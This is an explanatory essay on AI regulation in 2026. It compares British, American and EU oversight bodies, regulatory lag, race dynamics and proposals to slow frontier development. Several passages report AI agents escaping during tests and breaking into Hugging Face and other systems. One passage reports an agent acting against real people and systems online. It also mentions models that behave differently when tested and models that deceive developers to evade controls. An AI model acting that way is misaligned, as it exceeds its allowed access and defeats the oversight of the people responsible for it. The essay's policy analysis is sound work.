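Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The American equivalent is a small office in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

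| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | 145, with 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | 38 more posts proposed, subject to the 2027 EU budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand documents and access |
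| Power over developers | None | None | Can order changes or withdrawal, and fine up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The figures come from the AI Security Institute itself, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) sets out most of the EU's powers.

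AISI probably has the best information of the three. It was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But its researchers do not learn how companies train the top models, although AISI's website mentions privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Testing a finished model reveals little about the one a company will train next. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents.

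The AI Office can demand information, but it has to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

Regulators are short of expertise mainly because companies pay so much for it. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. An agency can rely on such people's sense of duty for a while, but it would struggle to grow tenfold that way. Agencies with expert staff can still make mistakes. AISI had to halt some of its work in the summer of 2026 after an agent it was testing acted against real people and systems on the internet.

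CAISI has also had excellent staff, including Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff is used in most of this debate, but its trouble has been political. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director resigned within months. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI in June from publishing its assessments of models. In a letter released that month, Senator Budd asked the White House about reports of such an order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

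An agency's budget limits the quality of its information as well as the number of its staff. AISI has warned that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). CAISI has about $15 million this year, or $1 for every $20,000 that companies invest in AI in the United States.

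The AI Office looks understaffed too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office has about 35 people on enforcement and should concentrate them on the few companies that train frontier models. That seems manageable for 35 good people if the companies have to answer their questions truthfully.

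### How far the legal powers reach

CAISSI has no authority over developers. Its remit is to arrange voluntary agreements and help write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual task for a safety tester. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to tests before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

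Yet the American government has shown that it can stop a model quickly. In mid-2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. Neither action required a new law. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests seem to have mattered little. Senior officials then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The government acted quickly, but it is hard to call this competent regulation when its own experts had so little influence.

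The EU has clear powers, but they may not cover research, where the most dangerous systems first appear. The AI Act exempts research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations escaped during tests. Lawyers argue that the exemption puts those tests out of the AI Office's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking believe that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the lawyers are right, a company could run a dangerous model on its own computers for months before the Act's main duties applied.

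The EU also relies heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to European leaders, which points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Fines also carry political risks. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

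### Too early to know, too late to change

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, is most worried by how slowly governments move compared with the technology. But acting earlier would not solve everything, because of a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

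Early predictions about AI illustrate the first half of the dilemma, that a new technology's effects are hard to foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. The AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in April 2021, sorted AI mainly by use, with stricter rules for systems that mark exams or screen job applicants. ChatGPT arrived 19 months later and could do both, along with thousands of other things, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The second half, that a technology is hard to control once people depend on it, is visible in places like Loudoun County, whose budget now depends on data centres.

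Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse, since nobody can foresee all the consequences. For AI, this means treating releases that can be undone differently from those that can't. A company can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, nobody can collect all the copies. The Commons committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in British policy. But flexibility helps less when the first clear evidence of harm could be a disaster.

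### How far AI moves while a rule is on its way

Regulatory lag is the time between a problem becoming visible and the enforcement of a rule that addresses it. If capability on some measure doubles every D months and the lag is L months, then when the rule is enforced, systems will be 2^(L/D) times as capable as those that prompted it. With a doubling every six months and a lag of 24 months, they would be 16 times as capable. Cutting the lag to 12 months would reduce this to 4 times. If AI progress sped up so that capability doubled every three months, a 24-month lag would make the figure 256 times.

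Six months is a realistic doubling time for some measures of AI capability. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by Britain's AI minister, reports AISI's estimate of how long a cybersecurity task the leading models can be relied on to finish. From late 2024 onwards, that length had been doubling every five months. At that rate it would grow about 28-fold in 24 months, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. That growth would not necessarily make models 28 times as dangerous. Rapid progress also affects some rules more than others. A list of dangerous abilities may be out of date before anyone enforces it, but a duty to guard a model's weights against theft makes sense at any level of capability.

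The AI Act's timetable shows how long a large legislature can take.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine developers of those models; original start of most high-risk rules |
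| 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | New start of rules for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New start of rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act cover uses in fields such as education, biometrics and migration. A law known as the AI Omnibus postponed most of them by 16 months. The Commission's November 2025 proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards were ready. The EU had therefore passed the Act before anyone had settled how companies should comply with it. DLA Piper (2025) gives the original timetable, Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* gives the extension for older models, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the postponed dates.

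The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, but 44 months still passed between ChatGPT's release and the day the Commission could fine anyone under them. A measure that doubles every six months grows about 160-fold in that time. National governments have been slow too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact.

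The AI Office moved much faster once it had its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' breaches, but the office found the documents insufficient and had demanded more by October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Five or six months from breach to investigation would be slow compared with the pace of the technology, but Australia had no such law and will still be writing one in 2027.

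American states have moved faster than the EU, but with weaker laws. A California senator introduced a frontier AI bill in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, then signed a milder one a year later, which took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027, about 22 months later. Both timelines are close to the 24 months in the example, even though the bills' sponsors dropped or softened many demands.

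### Ways to shorten the lag

Legislators can do some of the slow work before an emergency by writing a trigger into law. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar trigger that stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, and it did so four times in March 2020 without any debate. An AI law could require a developer to stop and add safeguards if its model passed a test of, say, the ability to build a biological weapon.

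Unlike a share index, which everyone can see, a model's capability has to be inferred from tests. A company that wants to avoid the trigger can test less thoroughly, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a possibility that AISI is studying. Computing power is easier to measure, so existing laws use it. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes a serious risk above 10^25. But such thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every nine months, the rate Barnett cited for image recognition, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need about an eighth of that 27 months later and would fall below California's threshold. The leading companies would probably remain above it, since they keep using more computing power, but cheaper imitators might not.

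Delegated powers deal with this by letting an agency update the details without a new statute. The Commission can change the EU's threshold this way. Similarly, members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can vote to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty. But an agency with discretion to tighten rules can usually loosen them too. US agencies may also face challenges in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so an agency that stretches an old power to cover a new kind of AI may lose years in litigation.

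Incident reporting shortens the first part of the lag, because regulators learn of problems sooner. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after OpenAI's security team recorded it.

Yet California's law was already in force in June and July, and it may not have covered either OpenAI breach. It requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators presumably wanted to spare companies from reporting trivial faults. As a result, regulators may not receive reports of near misses, which are the most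 useful because they arrive while there is still time to act.

### Do institutions have decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it is a mistake to compare regulators' speed with the pace of AI invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the pace of adoption determines how quickly AI changes society. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term isn't meant to belittle AI.

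AI progress can be divided into three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates with lawyers. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to rely on it is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings around the new motors, which took decades. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because regulators and insurers there already demand evidence.

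On this view, the major effects of AI will take decades to arrive, so a lag of a few years is tolerable. If AI took 30 years to spread, the EU's 44 months would be about an eighth of that time. Governments should therefore avoid drastic restrictions based on guesses and invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. In the lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

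Much of what happened in 2026 fits their account. AI has spread widely, but that doesn't mean organisations have changed how they work to make use of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of its recent range. If this continues, postponing the EU's rules on AI in schools and border control by 16 months will probably do limited damage.

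Narayanan and Kapoor can also claim some support from the summer's breaches. Narayan told Parliament that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", as one would expect of a normal technology with careless operators.

But the breaches also expose a gap in the argument. They all arose in testing or development environments. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's unreleased models for them to break into its systems. The harm came during the invention stage, before diffusion had begun, so regulators who watch how hospitals and law firms use AI would not have seen it. Hacking also fits the theory poorly in general, because a criminal can use a new model at once, without retraining a workforce or asking an insurer. Defenders can use the same model, and Anthropic gave them Mythos first for that reason, but a hospital with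 old computers may need years to fix the flaws the model finds.

AI companies are the other exception. They adopt their own models immediately, and METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration implies that adoption inside one company can speed up invention. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that the essay understates how much AI could change.

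Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about most of the economy, where institutions have years and perhaps decades to respond, but wrong about cyberattacks and what happens inside the leading laboratories. Regulators therefore need to be fast only in a narrow area with few companies in it. At present, though, British and American officials have no dedicated powers in that area, and the EU's may not apply there.

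### Could AI make governments faster?

If AI speeds up companies, it could speed up regulators too. Lizka Vaintrob made this case in *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, but argued that the US government adopts AI more slowly than the private sector because of procurement rules, old computer systems and difficulty in hiring, and that the gap could widen as AI improves. Agencies that still read documents by hand would then have to supervise companies that do most of their work with AI. A government that falls far behind may also rush to adopt AI in a crisis, with poor safeguards. Vaintrob therefore wanted agencies to start early with low-risk uses.

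Some governments have started using AI to help make regulations. In 2025 Britain's government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and it identified nearly the same themes as the officials who checked its work. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation had gone further by using Google's Gemini to draft regulations, including an unpublished aviation rule. Staff heard at a demonstration that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, and the department's chief lawyer told them that a rule only had to be "good enough". But a serious error in a rule can lead to injuries, or cause the rule to fail in court and force the department to start again.

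Faster drafting also leaves most of the lag in place. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, with 9 spent on analysis and drafting and 15 on consultation, votes and giving companies time to comply. If AI capability doubles every six months, systems will be 16 times as capable when the rule takes effect as when work on it began. Making analysis and drafting instantaneous would reduce that to 5.7 times, but if AI also shortened the doubling time to four months, it would rise back to 13.5. Consultation could even become slower, because anyone can now generate thousands of plausible comments. AI tools can also be used to remove rules. In 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency built one to pick out regulations for repeal.

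AI may help more with foresight. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, they had led by 20 points. A small agency could therefore afford near-professional forecasts on hundreds of questions, such as when open-weight models will match today's best hackers, and update them daily.

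However, these questions were resolved within months, and good scores on them don't show that AI can foresee events with few precedents. The best human forecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress. A regulator that uses a leading company's model to forecast what that company will do next also has a conflict of interest, which it could reduce by comparing models from rival developers. Deciding how much to delegate to such systems is a separate, harder problem.

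In 2020, British ministers had a reasonable worst-case scenario for Covid-19 for weeks before they acted on it. Better forecasts would not have given AISI the right to inspect an AI laboratory, which only Parliament can grant.

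## Can one country or company slow down while others continue?

A campaign to slow AI could win in Congress and still fail, because American law does not bind developers in China. If those developers continued, the most dangerous systems might arrive only a little later, and from less careful companies. Rival companies face the same problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support international work on tools that would let everyone slow down together, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

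### What a lead can buy

How far a country can slow down by itself depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and both advance at the same speed. If the United States is 24 months of full-speed work away from AI that people might lose control of, China would get there in month 33.

| What happens | US arrives | China arrives | First |
|---|---|---|---|
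| US stops for 4 months | Month 28 | Month 33 | US, by 5 months |
| US works at half speed for 12 months | Month 30 | Month 33 | US, by 3 months |
| US stops for 12 months | Month 36 | Month 33 | China, by 3 months |
| US works at half speed throughout | Month 48 | Month 33 | China, by 15 months |
| Both stop for 12 months | Month 36 | Month 45 | US, by 9 months |

If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the United States loses some of its lead, but it stays first if the delay is short. Whatever the United States does alone, someone builds the dangerous system by month 33, so a nine-month lead lets it delay that system by no more than the length of the lead.

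Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls slowing down while ahead "burning a lead". It is probably best to do this late, when the available models are most like the dangerous ones and researchers can learn most from them, but that requires knowing how close the danger is.

The example assumes that China's speed does not depend on what American companies do. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American methods, they would also slow down if American companies stopped, and the American lead would last longer. But if they stole an American model, the lead could end immediately.

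A single company has less room to slow down than a country, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can delay only three months before losing its lead, but a law that bound all American developers would let them use the country's full nine-month lead. Domestic rules are therefore useful even without an international deal, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about them.

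### If both sides fear losing control

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues that this description may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, a country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

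To see what follows, let a world led by one's own country be worth 1, a world led by the rival 0.2, a shared world 0.6 and extinction 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. These values are invented, but they give the following results for one country:

| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Own country slows | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Own country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | Half of 0.50 plus half of 0.08 = 0.29 |

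Rushing is much better if the rival rushes (0.29 against 0.08), but slowing is slightly better if the rival slows (0.54 against 0.50), even with no treaty to enforce it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. The situation is stable if both sides rush or if both slow, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government that announces that its rival will certainly race may therefore make the rival more likely to race.

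With these numbers, a country should still slow down only if it is at least 84 percent sure that its rival will. The result is also sensitive to these numbers. If the country valued a shared world at 0.5 instead of 0.6, slowing together would be worth 0.45, and it would rush even if its rival slowed.

Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. Suppose a government thinks the chance of extinction is 5 percent, no matter who builds superintelligence or how slowly. Rushing against a slower rival is now worth 0.95, while slowing together is worth 0.57, the same as racing together. That government would race whatever its rival did and would gain nothing from a deal to slow down. Carlsmith accepts that some governments may think this way.

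### Does AI have to be a race?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who founded AI Impacts, challenged the idea that competition makes AI development unstoppable. She argued that if a kind of AI would probably destroy whoever built it, building it is worth nothing to them, so someone might still build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to.

Even valuable technologies often advance slowly. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody opposed penicillin, yet 11 years passed between Alexander Fleming's observation in 1928 and the first serious attempt to make a drug from it. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any pressure as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless.

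Cooperation does not always need a treaty that covers everyone. Countries have separately decided not to genetically modify people, although doing so might make a country more competitive. Around 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged to keep nuclear research out of journals so that Germany could not use it. Researchers can also agree on precautions, funders can move their money elsewhere, and a practice can become disreputable.

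Few of these cases involved a race, however. No government feared that a rival would get a strep vaccine first, and penicillin was neglected in a way that AI is not. Szilard's group did face a rival, but its aim was to slow Germany, and the United States then built the bomb as fast as it could. Grace's main argument, that it makes no sense to race to build something that kills the winner, is stronger than her examples, but it persuades only people who believe that the winner would probably die.

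### What leaders asked for in 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for developers to slow the pace at which they improve AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons, which were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
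2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei did not propose to halt training. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

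A year or two is longer than the American lead, so Amodei's plan needs Chinese cooperation or a longer lead. He wants both. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and he wants it to maintain those restrictions. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. The argument for restricting exports is reasonable, but Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

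Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, but President Trump did not. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that were raising "things that won't happen". He also argued that winning would itself help with the risks.

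That last claim is partly right, since a country can use a lead for safety only if it has one. But a lead reduces the danger only if the country eventually uses it that way, and Trump did not say when that would happen. He also seems to think the danger is very low, like the government in the example that gains nothing from a deal. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies called the developers' concerns overblown or self-serving.

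His position then softened a little. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration also considered making its voluntary accord with AI companies legally binding. Neither measure would limit the speed of AI development.

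The most ambitious proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July. It is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. Both countries regulate frontier AI together, so neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

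Under this plan, companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The economy would still grow extremely fast, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's video about the scenario. The group knows that neither government is likely to agree soon. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo defended recommending "what would actually be good" even if the audience probably won't listen.

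On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a more modest proposal for a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). Britain will promote the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.

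As announced, the Manchester Compact does not include a speed limit. Its rules on disclosure and independent checks could still be useful, because countries would need something similar to verify a slowdown. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but its declarations are not binding. Its leaders also usually meet late in the year, which could be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

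### What China wants

Chinese leaders have shown more interest in controlling AI than in slowing it. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and that it had to be safe, reliable and controllable. That August, China's cabinet published a plan to raise the use of AI agents and similar tools in key sectors to more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Developers must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public.

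China has also cooperated on some AI issues. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, although he emphasised sharing the technology with poorer countries at least as much as its dangers. The hotline is the most recent step. None of these steps would slow frontier development, so they are weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown, though better evidence that it would discuss one.

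The Chinese public seems unlikely to demand a slowdown. In Edelman's 2025 survey, 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. The question was about trust, not speed, and the doubts about the Ipsos survey apply here too. Chinese citizens also cannot vote their leaders out, so the views of a few officials matter more.

Because China is behind, it has reasons both to support and to oppose a slowdown. A freeze could make the American lead permanent, but a slowdown that allowed followers to catch up might be attractive. The 2040 plan offers the second kind, which makes it easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington.

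### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. No incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

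*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a complete six-week halt would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

But Anthropic did not halt its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. To produce this estimate, the AI Futures Project modeled how human researchers, AI and computing power together improve AI, then compared the model's forecasts with and without the delay. The estimate is a median because the results vary with the group's uncertain assumptions.

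The delay is short because researchers keep testing ideas with the existing model, which is nearly as good, and can use what they learn when pretraining begins. If the new model would have made research 6 percent faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days would set research back about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the modeled delay is slightly too short, but even twice that would be less than a week.

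If that is right, the delay also set Anthropic back very little, since two or three days is about 1 percent of its lead over Chinese developers. Lifland's estimate, which accounts for the research that continued, conflicts with Amodei's description of the sacrifice as "very substantial". However, the estimate leaves out what Anthropic did with the six weeks. If better security prevented the theft of a model, it could protect a lead of many months.

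At the same time, Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The table shows how long such waits would delay later stages of AI, according to the AI Futures Project's model.

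| Wait after each new model | Stage postponed | Median or central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
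| 60–90 days | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The total delay can be longer than one waiting period because the period applies again to each new model. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that these delays are far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wanted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h.

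Lifland is less critical of the 14 days, partly because they give Anthropic practice at a method that could later become much stricter. He and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, and that careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China insisted on racing, the group would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

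### What an agreed slowdown would need

Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement. Large data centres are a good place to start because they are hard to hide. Research is harder to detect, since a better training method can fit on a laptop. Amodei therefore wants evaluators inside the companies, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. China and the United States would probably find it much harder to let each other's evaluators into their companies than to count each other's chips.

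Inspectors have to catch serious violations in time for others to respond, even if they miss minor ones. For this reason, negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement would need a similar margin. If a secret project could overtake everyone else in six months, inspections would be too slow if they took nine months to find it.

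The second requirement is control of computing power. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 percent of AI chips. If the total has been tripling every year, the missing 1 percent is about as much as the whole world had four years earlier. A secret project with those chips would be far behind at first, but better methods would let it do more with them each year. The agreement would have to shrink the hidden stock or limit research into those methods.

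It is also unclear what the limit should apply to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could make its models considerably more capable without crossing the limit. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because that does not require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is.

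Finally, the parties would have to agree on how the slowdown ends. Barnett thought that a pause might last for decades because nobody could say what would justify ending it. Pachocki's proposal ties each step to progress in monitoring AI. This would give researchers a definite goal, but no test yet exists that both governments trust. A fixed date is simpler, though safety research may not be ready by then.

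Countries should also plan for the agreement breaking down. In the 2040 scenario, they deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith mentions the related idea of building data centres where an attack could destroy them if cooperation failed. A country that broke the agreement could then lose the computers it needed to benefit from breaking it. This might deter cheating, but a false alarm could also lead to war.

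Much of the preparation for a slowdown could begin before anyone agrees to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability. This requires little of either government and would save time if one later decided to slow down.

### How a slowdown could make things worse

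The oldest objection to slowing down alone is that less careful developers would catch up. Grace describes a version from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, in which campaigners have most influence in the United States and on companies that already worry about safety, so they may hold back the developers they would most like to win. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not set the rules. This objection is a good reason to keep any unilateral slowdown shorter than the developer's or country's lead. It is much weaker against a deal that binds everyone, and it assumes that the leader would build safe AI, which is the point in dispute.

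Mowshowitz uses the objection against Anthropic, which stays near the front partly so that others will copy its safety practices, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". He argues that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

Barnett fears a sudden jump in capability after a pause, partly because companies could accumulate computing power in the meantime. If they stopped training for two years but kept buying enough chips to triple their computing power each year, they would have nine times as much when they resumed. An agreement could also limit chip production, or allow companies to keep training slowly. Either would reduce the jump, but limits on chips would anger a powerful industry, and slow training would shorten the delay.

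The hardest objection to answer is that enforcement concentrates power, because stronger enforcement makes the problem worse. Carlsmith worries most about this and about unwisely giving ground to authoritarian governments. An organisation that could inspect every large data centre and decide who may train advanced AI would have enormous power. If one government or a few companies gained control of it, they could use safety as a reason to deny everyone else permission.

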